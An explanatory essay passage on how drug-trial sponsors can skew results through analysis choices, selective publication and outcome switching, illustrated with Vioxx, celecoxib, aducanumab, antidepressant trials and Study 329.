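Regulators can intervene at this early stage. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on patients in the United States must first send the FDA its plans, and can usually start after 30 days unless the agency objects. For later trials, the FDA can block a plan that clearly cannot meet its stated aims. Companies also meet with the agency to discuss endpoints before large trials, and can ask for a written agreement on the design.

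Unlike a monitoring committee, the FDA can reject an endpoint before the trial begins, and a company that hopes for approval has a strong reason to listen. The agency also receives the results of the company's earlier studies of the drug, so it may know as well as the company does which endpoints would make the drug look good.

The main limit is that the FDA judges whether a trial can support approval, and a trial with a convenient endpoint may well do so. *Protocol for the development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* notes that regulators have accepted surrogates such as blood pressure and cholesterol. It also notes that a surrogate can lead to accelerated approval before anyone has confirmed that the drug benefits patients, as happened with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. If several endpoints are acceptable, the company can propose the one that suits it best. Some trials of drugs already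 on sale also need no advance FDA review, provided the company doesn't intend them to support a new use or a significant change to the label.

Reporting standards now cover surrogate endpoints as well. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for the protocols of trials whose main endpoint is a surrogate. The same team's *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* covers the articles that report the results. Like the general SPIRIT checklist, both can expose a weak choice of endpoint but not prevent one.

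## Analysis: who is counted, for how long, and by what method

When the heart-failure trial ends, its database shows when each patient took the drug, when some of them stopped, and what happened to them. The sponsor's statisticians then use those records to compare the arms, and by this point the sponsor may know which treatment each patient took. The sponsor can change the result without altering any records by choosing which patients and events to count, much as an AI developer can change a test's result by choosing how to score it.

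### From 20 against 20 to 10 against 20

In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. Twenty in each arm have a heart attack, so the drug appears to have no effect. But 10 of the 20 in the drug arm had stopped taking the drug before their heart attack. An analyst who counts only heart attacks that occurred during treatment reports 10 in the drug arm and 20 in the placebo arm. The drug now seems to halve the risk, and the difference is barely statistically significant on a simple test (p = 0.048).

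An intention-to-treat analysis would give 20 against 20, because it keeps all patients in their randomly assigned arm, whatever they took afterwards. Patients who stop a drug are not a random selection. Some stop because they feel unwell, and the drug may be the reason. If a failing heart makes a patient breathless and they stop the tablets a week before a heart attack, the on-treatment count leaves out an event that the trial should detect.

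Counting only events that occur on treatment also has a legitimate use. If a drug does harm only while patients are taking it, and half of them stop early, later unrelated events dilute the difference between the groups. An intention-to-treat analysis, which counts those events, then makes the drug look safer than it is for people who keep taking it. It makes sense to report both analyses, but a sponsor that has seen both can report only the one it prefers.

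The cut-off date matters for a similar reason. Every trial needs one because reports keep arriving after the last visit, and an event reported a day late doesn't count. Analysts must also decide when to stop counting a patient who leaves the trial. Usually they include data only up to the day the patient leaves, which statisticians call censoring. This doesn't bias the results if the patients who leave would have fared like those who stay, but it does if they leave because they are getting worse.

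The analysis also needs a rule for missing measurements. Suppose that in a dementia trial every patient loses three points on a memory scale over 18 months, whether they take the drug or a placebo. After six months, when patients have lost one point, 30% of the drug arm drops out because of side effects, while everyone on placebo stays. If the analyst uses each patient's last recorded score as their final score, the drug arm's average loss is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 points, against 3 on placebo, so a drug that does nothing for memory appears to slow the decline by a fifth.

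Finally, an analyst can look for a benefit in subgroups, such as women or patients over 70. If the drug is useless and the analyst tests ten unrelated subgroups, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

### VIGOR: one cut-off for the stomach, another for the heart

VIGOR is the Merck trial of Vioxx (rofecoxib) whose authors suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. Its 8,076 patients had rheumatoid arthritis and took either naproxen or twice the approved osteoarthritis dose of Vioxx (Berman, 2021, *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*). Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, and patients taking it did have about half as many serious problems in the upper gut.

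The monitoring board first met in October 1999, according to *Timeline* (2007), NPR's chronology of the drug. By its second meeting, a month later, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. In December the board let the trial continue but wanted Merck to plan an analysis of the heart results before the trial ended.

The trial ended on 10 February 2000. Stomach problems counted if they were reported by 9 March, but heart problems counted only up to 10 February. Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks that missed the earlier cut-off, and none on naproxen did. The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, set out the difference five years later. These are the figures from Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*:

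| Patients | Heart attacks, Vioxx | Heart attacks, naproxen | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| All, with the three later events | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |
| No medical reason to take aspirin, as published | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.63 to 10.02 |
| No medical reason to take aspirin, with the three later events | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.91 to 12.78 |

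According to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, Merck said that the three events came after the cut-off and did not materially change the conclusions. Thomas Schnitzer, an investigator from outside the company, defended the article in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He argued that researchers settle the rules beforehand and do not change them later, and that a fourfold risk is essentially the same as a fivefold one. He also said that the monitoring board had set the cut-off for heart events. But he and ten other authors had written to the journal that Merck chose the date, after the board asked for the heart analysis shortly before the trial ended.

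Whoever set the date in advance could not have known about those three heart attacks, so the date alone does not prove manipulation. Still, Merck must have known from the board's request that the heart data were worrying, and counting harms for a shorter time than benefits could only make the drug look better. The later decision to leave the three heart attacks out of the article is harder to defend because, according to Curfman and colleagues, at least two of the authors knew about them by July 2000, more than four months before it appeared.

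Schnitzer is right that the overall risk barely changed. The article's presentation of the figures probably misled readers more than the missing events did. Berman points out that it gave the stomach risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the heart risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx. Readers therefore saw a relative risk of 0.2 instead of one between four and five. The article also suggested that the extra risk was confined to the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin because of their medical history. Among everyone else, the published count was nine events on Vioxx and four on naproxen, with a confidence interval that extended to a tenfold risk, so it was not good evidence that Vioxx was safe for them.

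The editors also said that someone had deleted data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before Merck's team first submitted it. Schnitzer replied that the deleted table had been empty.

Merck did give the later figures to the FDA. Its lawyer, Ted Mayer, said in a reply to the BMJ article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) that the company had presented them at a public hearing in February 2001. Karha and Topol reproduce a broader count of serious heart and circulation problems, in which the risk on Vioxx was 2.38 times that on naproxen (1.39 to 4.00). The editors of the journal that published the trial also learned of the missing events in 2001, but say they believed until late 2005 that the authors had found out too late to include them.

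The board noticed the imbalance and got Merck to analyse it. The board's members were rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, which Mayer called fitting for a stomach trial. An ideal board would also have had a cardiologist, and might have stopped the trial earlier or insisted on the same cut-off for both kinds of event. It would still have had no say over what went into the article.

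### Deaths after the last tablet

Merck also tested whether Vioxx could delay or slow Alzheimer's disease. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) reconstructed the death counts from company documents and trial data that emerged in litigation. The analysis plan for safety was intention-to-treat, so the researchers had followed most patients even after they stopped the tablets. In the largest trial, which enrolled people with mild memory problems, the deaths were as follows:

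| When the patient died | Vioxx (725 patients) | Placebo (732 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| On treatment, or within 14 days of the last dose | 24 | 15 |
| Later | 17 | 5 |
| All deaths | 41 | 20 |

A difference of 24 to 15 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2 on a simple test), but 41 to 20 is much harder to attribute to chance (p is about 0.01).

Merck's internal intention-to-treat analyses of the data available in April 2001 put the death rate on Vioxx at 2.55 times the placebo rate in this trial (1.17 to 5.56) and 4.43 times in a smaller one (1.26 to 15.53). In July the company sent the FDA an on-treatment count that combined the trials, with 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on Vioxx and 17 among 1,075 on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal say that Merck did not submit the intention-to-treat analyses to the FDA or publish them in a timely way. The two journal articles, published in 2004 and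 2005, reported deaths without testing the difference statistically and called the drug "well tolerated".

The 2004 article described the deaths in the smaller trial, nine on Vioxx and two on placebo, as "non-drug related". The 14-day limit also came from Merck's own protocol, and there is a reasonable case for it, since a drug is less likely to have caused a death that happens months after the last dose. But that is a judgement about individual deaths, which randomisation makes unnecessary when comparing the arms, and here the arms differed most after patients had stopped treatment.

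Merck later released the findings of a 20-month investigation commissioned by its board. The investigation concluded that senior managers had acted with integrity in developing, testing and marketing Vioxx. In the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, a securities lawyer not involved in the litigation said the conclusion could not surprise anyone, because Merck's own counsel had reached it.

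The large trial had no monitoring committee. A good committee would have seen the deaths in each arm, including those after treatment, and could have recommended stopping the trial. In a video report for JAMA, Mitchell says that Merck instead extended one of the trials and re-enrolled patients, and links eight deaths during that period to Vioxx. A committee could have prevented some of those deaths, but Merck would still have decided which count of deaths to send to the FDA.

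In September 2004, the board monitoring another Vioxx trial, in people who had had colon polyps, recommended ending it because significantly more patients were having heart problems on Vioxx than on placebo. Merck then took the drug off the market (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*).

### CLASS: six months out of twelve

Celecoxib (Celebrex) is a painkiller of the same type as Vioxx, and its maker, Pharmacia, also wanted to show that it was easier on the stomach. The CLASS trial compared 3,987 patients on celecoxib with 1,996 on diclofenac and 1,985 on ibuprofen, two older painkillers, according to *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*. A 2000 article on the trial reported fewer ulcers on celecoxib after six months. The article's authors already had data showing no advantage for celecoxib over the full 12 months but did not disclose this, according to *Reporting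 bias in medical research*.

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. If 10 patients on the new drug and 20 on the old one get ulcers in the first six months, and the figures are reversed in the next six, the new drug halves the risk at six months but makes no difference at 12. An analyst who knows both totals can choose when to end the analysis.

The investigators' defence was based on censoring. Many patients left the trial, and those on diclofenac who had stomach pain may have left before they developed an ulcer. The diclofenac patients who remained would then have been less prone to ulcers, which would have biased the comparison in later months against celecoxib. This could well be true, and it would be a good reason to publish both results and explain the discrepancy, but it doesn't justify withholding the longer result, especially since patients were also leaving during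 the first six months.

Celecoxib may really be easier on the gut than older painkillers. *Patient-level pooled analysis of adjudicated gastrointestinal outcomes in celecoxib clinical trials* combined 52 trials with more than 51,000 patients and found fewer serious gut problems on celecoxib, although many of those trials were not designed to study such problems. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* nevertheless calls the six-month data misleading, and a company can mislead doctors about a trial even if its claims about the drug are true.

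No monitoring committee could have blocked this, because the authors already had the trial's data when they chose the six-month figures for the write-up. A committee that is still at work can at least protest. Pink Sheet's *AstraZeneca Vaccine’s ‘Big Gap’* reports that in March 2021 the board monitoring AstraZeneca's US trial of its Covid vaccine objected that the company had announced incomplete results. AstraZeneca issued updated figures within days, and its estimate of the vaccine's efficacy fell from 79% to 76%. The board had no authority over the announcement, but it succeeded because it knew the newer data and was willing to complain.

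### Aducanumab: stopped for futility, then revived

In 2015 Biogen began EMERGE and ENGAGE, two nearly identical trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, with about 1,650 patients in each. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The main measure was a dementia rating that covers six areas of daily life and runs from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning worse dementia.

The plan included a futility analysis, which estimates partway through a trial whether it still has a realistic chance of success. *Amyloid-β and α-Synuclein Immunotherapy* notes that an independent group ran the analysis on pooled data from both trials. The group found the drug was unlikely to succeed, and Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019.

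About seven months later, the company announced that the drug had worked in EMERGE after all. According to *Comparative Analysis of Aducanumab, Zagotenemab and Pioglitazone as Targeted Treatment Strategies*, the company said that the first analysis had used a less accurate statistical approach and that a larger data set produced a different result. The larger set added about three months of data. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that EMERGE patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points and those on the high dose by 1.35, a difference of 0.39 points, or 22%. In ENGAGE, according to *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*, the high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group.

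The tr researchers suggested that protocol changes explained the disagreement. Biogen had started with a lower dose for people carrying a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling on the drug, and later allowed them the full dose. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that because the trials enrolled at different speeds, 29% of patients in EMERGE reached full dosing but only 22% in ENGAGE.

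This explanation is possible, but it accounts for little of the gap between the trials. If the benefit rose in proportion to the share of patients on the full dose, ENGAGE should have shown about three-quarters of EMERGE's benefit, or 0.3 points, and it showed none. Chance could have produced the rest of the gap, but it could equally have produced the good result in EMERGE. Biogen also looked for an explanation only after it knew which trial had failed.

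Stopping early also weakened the evidence. Only 874 of the 1,643 patients in EMERGE and 938 of the 1,653 in ENGAGE completed the study, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*. The comparison at 78 weeks therefore depended heavily on assumptions about patients with no final score. Figures for smaller groups are very unreliable. *Japanese Subgroup Analyses from EMERGE and ENGAGE, Phase 3 Clinical Trials* reports a benefit of 1.19 points for the high dose among Japanese patients in EMERGE, three times the overall figure, but only 27 Japanese patients across the trial's three arms had final scores.

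An ideal committee might have saved Biogen from this. Pooling the trials made sense only if the drug worked about equally well in both. Averaging a benefit of 0.39 with no benefit gives less than 0.2, which looks like failure even though one trial was heading for success. Committee members who saw the two trials' results diverging could have recommended waiting for the extra data. But once Biogen had ended the trials and knew the results, it alone decided how to present one success and one failure.

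*Conventional Versus New Treatment* reports that ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against the drug and one abstained. The agency gave it accelerated approval in June 2021, and three advisers then resigned. The European regulator refused it that December.

### What a plan written in advance can protect

The usual safeguard is a statistical analysis plan. Before unblinding, the sponsor writes down which patients it will count, up to what date, how it will treat missing data and which test it will use. This works because the statisticians don't yet know which choices will help the drug, so it depends on the firewall. If anyone who shapes the plan has seen or guessed the results by arm, a date before the official unblinding is little evidence that the choices were made blind. VIGOR's heart analysis is a doubtful case for this reason, since the sponsor planned it after the monitoring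 board had signalled concern.

An intact firewall protects one part of the analysis, but only if the sponsor follows the plan and readers can check that it did. The plan for the dementia trials included an intention-to-treat analysis. Merck carried out that analysis, then sent the FDA a different one.

Departures from the plan can also be subtle. In a trial of esketamine for depression, the plan allowed a test of the lower dose only if the higher dose had succeeded. This rule prevents a company from testing several doses and reporting whichever one passes as a success. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* found that the higher dose failed, but the published article presented a test of the lower dose anyway.

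Even a sponsor that follows its plan exactly has some freedom. The plan may describe the main endpoint in detail and the side effects in a few lines. It may leave the handling of missing data to the statistician's judgement, or allow extra analyses after unblinding. It also rarely covers what to conclude when two trials disagree.

### Defining the effect before choosing the method

In 2019 drug regulators and companies agreed on a guideline, ICH E9(R1) from the International Council for Harmonisation, that addresses part of this problem. Under the guideline, sponsors should define exactly which treatment effect they want to estimate before they choose a method. The definition, called an estimand, must cover the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary figure, and how the analysis will handle events such as stopping the drug or switching to another one.

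The invented heart-attack trial shows how much depends on that last item. Add that 30 patients stopped taking the drug, including the ten who later had heart attacks, and that nobody stopped the placebo. The same records then give these answers:

| Approach | Question | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How many patients had a heart attack, whether or not they kept taking the treatment? | 20 | 20 |
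| While on treatment | How many had one before stopping? | 10 | 20 |
| Composite | How many had one or stopped the treatment? | 40 | 20 |
| Hypothetical | How many would have had one if nobody had stopped? | Depends on a model | 20 |

Depending on the approach, the drug looks useless, twice as good as the placebo, or twice as bad, and each figure is a correct answer to a different question. The guideline also describes a fifth approach, which looks only at a particular kind of patient, such as those who would tolerate the drug.

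Under the guideline, a sponsor has to state its question openly and test how much the answer depends on its assumptions about missing data. A regulator can object before the trial starts if "while on treatment" is the wrong question for a drug that many people stop taking. After unblinding, the sponsor cannot switch questions without contradicting its own documents. But the sponsor still proposes the question, and if its earlier studies suggest that many patients will stop the drug, it may know which approach will make the drug look best.

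### When someone else analyses the data

Reanalysing a trial's data shows how much the original analysts' choices mattered. *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) found 37 published reanalyses, 13 of which (35%) reached a different interpretation from the original article. In nine of the 13, the new interpretation was that more patients should receive the treatment, so reanalysis does not always count against the treatment. Entirely independent researchers did only five of the 37. The 35% is a poor estimate of how often reanalysis would change the interpretation of trials in general, because people are more likely to reanalyse a trial, and to publish the result, if something looks wrong.

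The later European study instead started from a defined set of 62 main studies that the European Medicines Agency had assessed. Its researchers sought the data for all 62, obtained them for only ten, and reproduced the conclusions of all ten. They report this as 16% of the 62 because they counted the 52 without data as not reproducible, so the figure reflects access to data more than error. Ten successes out of ten are encouraging, but would not be very surprising even if one conclusion in five were wrong. Companies may also be more willing to share data when they are sure of the result.

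Going back to patients' original records is harder still. The FDA required such a review of heart outcomes in RECORD, a trial of a diabetes drug, and Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues reached results similar to the original ones. Independent researchers examining FOURIER, a trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab, did not get the forms on individual patients from regulators. According to MDedge, European and Canadian regulators gave them the company's full study report, but the FDA said it would need up to seven years. The researchers said the trial's own committee had reclassified 91 deaths from "undetermined" to "sudden cardiac" without documented evidence. Marc Sabatine, one of the trial's leaders, rejected their separate claim that nobody had performed autopsies.

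People who reanalyse a trial also make choices. Critics of PACE, a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, applied an earlier version of its analysis plan and reported that the benefits disappeared. In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the original investigators reply that the critics had no clear plan of their own, left out one of the four arms and corrected too strictly for multiple tests. Both sides could point to a plan, so it matters who changed the plan, when, and what they knew at the time.

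Outsiders can make mistakes too, but the argument for independent analysis is that they have no product to protect and that the academics who sign a company's article often cannot check it. Jeffrey Lisse was the first author of the article on ADVANTAGE, another Vioxx trial, and the article omitted some patients' deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes him as saying that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial, wrote the first draft and sent it to him for editing. He had relied on the heart data the company gave him.

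JUPITER's use of an academic statistician was a better arrangement. A statistician in that position can run the planned analysis and also check whether another reasonable method would change the answer. This costs far less than a new trial and avoids waiting years for a regulator to release the files. But a statistician hired to analyse the data may have no right to publish them, and a company that controls the article can still leave out the inconvenient result.

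## Selective publication and outcome switching

After the heart-failure company analyses its trial, it decides what to tell doctors. It can publish the results or withhold them. If it publishes, it can lead with the main outcome it chose in advance or with another that turned out better, a practice known as outcome switching. It can also write a more favourable conclusion than the results support.

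The monitoring committee has normally finished its work by the time a company decides which results to publish. It also usually watches only one trial or a few related ones, while the company can choose from all its finished trials. If a company runs six trials and publishes only the three that succeeded, all six committees may have done their jobs perfectly.

### What readers see if only the successes appear

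Researchers often express a drug's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.20 standard deviations, and many trials test it with about 200 patients in each arm. Each trial's estimate then has a standard error of about 0.10, which is how far chance typically moves it from the true effect.

A trial shows a significant benefit if its result is above 1.96 × 0.10, or 0.196. That is almost the same as the true effect, so about half of the trials (52%) succeed. If only those appear in journals, the average published effect is

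0.20 + 0.10 × φ(−0.04) / [1 − Φ(−0.04)] ≈ 0.28

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, Φ is the share of the curve below that point, and −0.04 is the distance from the true effect to the threshold in standard errors. The journals exaggerate the benefit by almost 40%, although every article reports its own trial correctly. The same calculation for other drugs gives:

| True effect | Share of trials that appear | Average published effect |
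|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 0.40 | 98% | 0.41 |

Selective publication adds almost nothing to the apparent effect of a strong drug, but it makes a useless drug look nearly as good in the journals as one with a true effect of 0.20. The trial records of those two drugs differ mainly in how many trials are missing, which readers can't see. Pooling the published trials in a meta-analysis makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

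### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

To count unpublished trials, researchers need a complete list of trials. The FDA has one for each drug it considers for approval, because companies must register every trial they intend to use in an application. Companies must also specify their methods in advance and report the results those methods give. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with articles in medical journals. When they could find no article on a trial, they asked the company whether one had been published.

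| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive.

The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgement are examples of outcome switching. All 11 trials had failed on the main outcome in their protocols, but each article highlighted a positive result as if it were the main one. Nine articles omitted the result for the original outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence.

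The average effect across all 74 trials was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's files, but the average in the journals was 0.41, so the published benefit was about a third too large. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Most of the overall exaggeration came from unpublished trials being left out. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15, so omitting the unpublished trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest of the increase, to 0.41, came from differences between the articles and the FDA's data on the same trials.

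Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. Editors' decisions are unlikely to fully explain the 11 rewritten trials, because editors did not write the articles. The study also has no independently funded trials for comparison, so it measures selective publication, not the sponsor effect itself. Oostrom's estimates, which compare funders, also suggest that missing trials explain much of the sponsor effect in psychiatric drug trials.

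### What had improved by the follow-up

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | Four newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Trials that were not positive but had an accurate article | 11% | 47% |
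| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Of the 30 newer trials, 15 were positive, and journals published all of them as positive. Of the other 15, seven had accurate articles, six had no article, and two appeared only in a joint article that reported a favourable result. That article did not handle dropouts as planned. With the planned method, the pooled effect of the two trials would have been small and could easily have been due to chance (0.10, interval −0.08 to 0.28).

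So selective publication had become less common, and the researchers found no sign of it for the two newest drugs. But five of the six missing trials were of a single drug, vilazodone. Their absence made it look 75% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files (an effect size of 0.28 against 0.16).

None of those six trials has a public registry number in the researchers' list. All 22 trials with one appeared in a journal, though two appeared only in the joint article. This fits the idea that registration makes a trial harder to hide, but the unregistered trials may just be older, from a time when hiding a failure was less risky.

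In a second analysis, limited to doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared. But the agency chooses doses partly because they did well in trials, so this analysis leaves out many of the failures that a company would want to hide. The follow-up also covers only benefits, and no drug in it is newer than 2013. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registration and reporting played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway.

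### Reboxetine

The FDA's reviews are much less useful for a drug it never approved. Reboxetine, a Pfizer antidepressant, went on sale in several European countries but not in the United States. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses treatments for the public health system, asked Pfizer for its unpublished trials. Pfizer supplied most of the missing data only after the institute said in a preliminary report that, without them, nobody could show that the drug was beneficial.

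Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010), in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients had never appeared in a journal. The published trials had overstated the drug's advantage over placebo by up to 115%. Across all 13 trials, patients on reboxetine were not significantly more likely to recover than those on placebo, and were less likely to recover than those on the most common type of antidepressant.

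### Protocols compared with articles

Ethics committees keep the protocols of the trials they approve, whoever pays for them, so researchers can use their files to measure how common outcome switching is outside drug applications. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared the protocols of 102 published trials, approved by ethics committees in and around Copenhagen in 1994 and 1995, with every article on each trial. The trials had 3,736 outcomes in total.

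In 51 of the 82 trials with an identifiable main outcome (62%), the main outcome in the articles differed from the one in the protocol. Some articles demoted the original main outcome or left it out, and others introduced a new one. None of the articles with a new main outcome mentioned a change to the protocol.

The articles were also more likely to give full data for significant results. For measures of benefit, the odds were 2.4 times as high as for non-significant results (interval 1.4 to 4.0). If articles gave full data for half of the non-significant outcomes, for example, they would give it for 71% of the significant ones. The researchers also asked the people who ran the trials whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the documents showed unreported outcomes in all 42 cases.

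However, much of the switching did not make the results look better. It favoured a significant main outcome in 16 of the 51 trials and a non-significant one in 14, and its direction was mixed or unclear in the rest. Some of the changes may therefore have come from poorly written protocols or honest second thoughts. Some non-significant results may also have been welcome, for instance if they concerned side effects.

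The problem extended beyond industry. The preference for significant results did not clearly vary with who had funded the trial. *Outcome reporting bias in randomized trials* (Chan, Krleža-Jerić and colleagues, 2004) then looked at 48 trials with Canadian government funding. According to *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*, 42 of them had at least one unreported measure of benefit.

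Publicly funded researchers also leave whole studies unpublished. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* lists several groups of studies followed from approval or funding to publication. In one group, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, the odds of publication were 12 times as high for studies with significant results, though the interval is very wide (2.5 to 60). A researcher with nothing to sell may still want an interesting result and may not bother to write up a dull one, but a manufacturer's favourable results all favour the same product.

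### Study 329

The best-documented case of outcome switching by a company concerns paroxetine (Paxil), an antidepressant made by SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline. Study 329 compared it with a placebo and an older antidepressant, imipramine, in 275 adolescents with depression. Martin Keller and colleagues reported the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

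Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) later compared the article with company documents that emerged in litigation. The protocol listed two main outcomes and six secondary ones, and paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on any of them. The company and its investigators tested at least 19 others, and the article featured the four on which paroxetine did better. If 27 outcomes were unrelated, a useless drug would have about an even chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one. These outcomes were related because most measured depression in slightly different ways, so a chance benefit on one could easily come with benefits on others.

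Keller and his co-authors have said that the academics among them, not the company, added the extra measures before unblinding because the original depression scale had known weaknesses. If so, they chose the measures without knowing the results, and adding them was reasonable. But the authors knew the results when they wrote the article and had to decide whether to say plainly that the drug had failed on the outcomes in the protocol.

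According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the article from a summary of SmithKline Beecham's final report, with limited input from the named authors. The article credited her with "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham then sent it to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents, a use the FDA had not approved. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company for consumer fraud over its reporting of trials in children.

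In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial using the company's data. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, differences that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The researchers also found more harms with both drugs, including more suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine.

The records of those harms had been hard to interpret. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the team had the original case report forms for 34% of participants and used them to reclassify events, such as suicidal behaviour that the original investigators had recorded as unstable mood. Even an ideal monitoring committee could have missed the problem if it had worked from the original categories.

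Le Noury and colleagues had to use their own judgement to reclassify events, and they weren't neutral, since two of them, David Healy and Jon Jureidini, had worked as experts for people suing the company over paroxetine. Their finding on benefit is more secure because it uses the outcomes in the company's protocol. The case still matters to researchers who pool trials of antidepressants in adolescents. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) say that reanalyses have found major reporting problems in influential trials, and they tested how far older trials with poor data had affected their estimates.

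### Conclusions that go further than the results

A company can report every planned outcome correctly and still mislead readers in the last paragraph of the article. It might write that a drug "improved symptoms" because patients got better while taking it, even though patients on placebo improved just as much. It might also mention a failed main outcome only briefly and emphasize a subgroup that did well.

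Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) examined 72 articles on randomised trials whose main outcome was not statistically significant. In 42 of them (58%), the abstract's conclusion presented the treatment more favourably than that result justified. Those trials had a mixture of funders. The Cochrane reviewers, who did compare funders, found that conclusions agreed with results less often in industry studies than in other studies.

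Companies also have to be more careful with regulators than with journals. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a comparison between FDA reviews of new drugs and journal articles on the same trials. Nine of 99 conclusions had changed in the articles, all in favour of the new drug. That is a fairly small share, but nine changes would rarely all go in the same direction by chance.

This is the easiest of the three practices to detect, because a reader can compare the conclusion with the tables in the same article. To detect a switched outcome, the reader also needs the trial's protocol, and an unpublished trial has no article to check.

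### Registration

Leading medical journals have required trials to be registered since 2005, which lets outsiders check an article against its trial's registration. Turner and colleagues report that registrations rose by 73% in five months of that year.

The journals have not enforced the rule consistently. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined a random sample of 559 published trials. Only four were unregistered, but 92 (16.5%) were registered after the trial was over, when the sponsor could already know the results. Another 74 had a missing or unclear main outcome on the register. Of the 389 that had registered a clear outcome in advance, 130 (33%) still changed at least one main outcome before publication, although registration made those changes visible.

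### Journals that let switched outcomes stand

If a trial's original outcome is on a public register, a journal can compare it with the article before publication. To test whether leading journals did so, a team at Oxford checked all 67 trials published over six weeks in late 2015 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows authors to change an outcome after a trial starts if they disclose and explain the change.

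The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without labeling them as new. The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journal a correction letter for each. The journals published 23 of these. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, and *The Lancet* published most of those it received but took an average of 150 days.

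The editors gave various reasons. *JAMA* said errors in a registry entry were mainly a matter for the people who run the registry. The *New England Journal of Medicine* denied that it required authors to follow CONSORT, and said interested readers could compare the article with the protocol and registry entry themselves. That comparison took the Oxford team one to seven hours per trial, so few doctors are likely to attempt it.

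Editors at *Annals* replied that planned outcomes sometimes prove to be poor ones, and that advance specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They have a point, since researchers learn things during a trial. But CONSORT already allows researchers to change outcomes, and the Oxford team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change, which could be done in one sentence.

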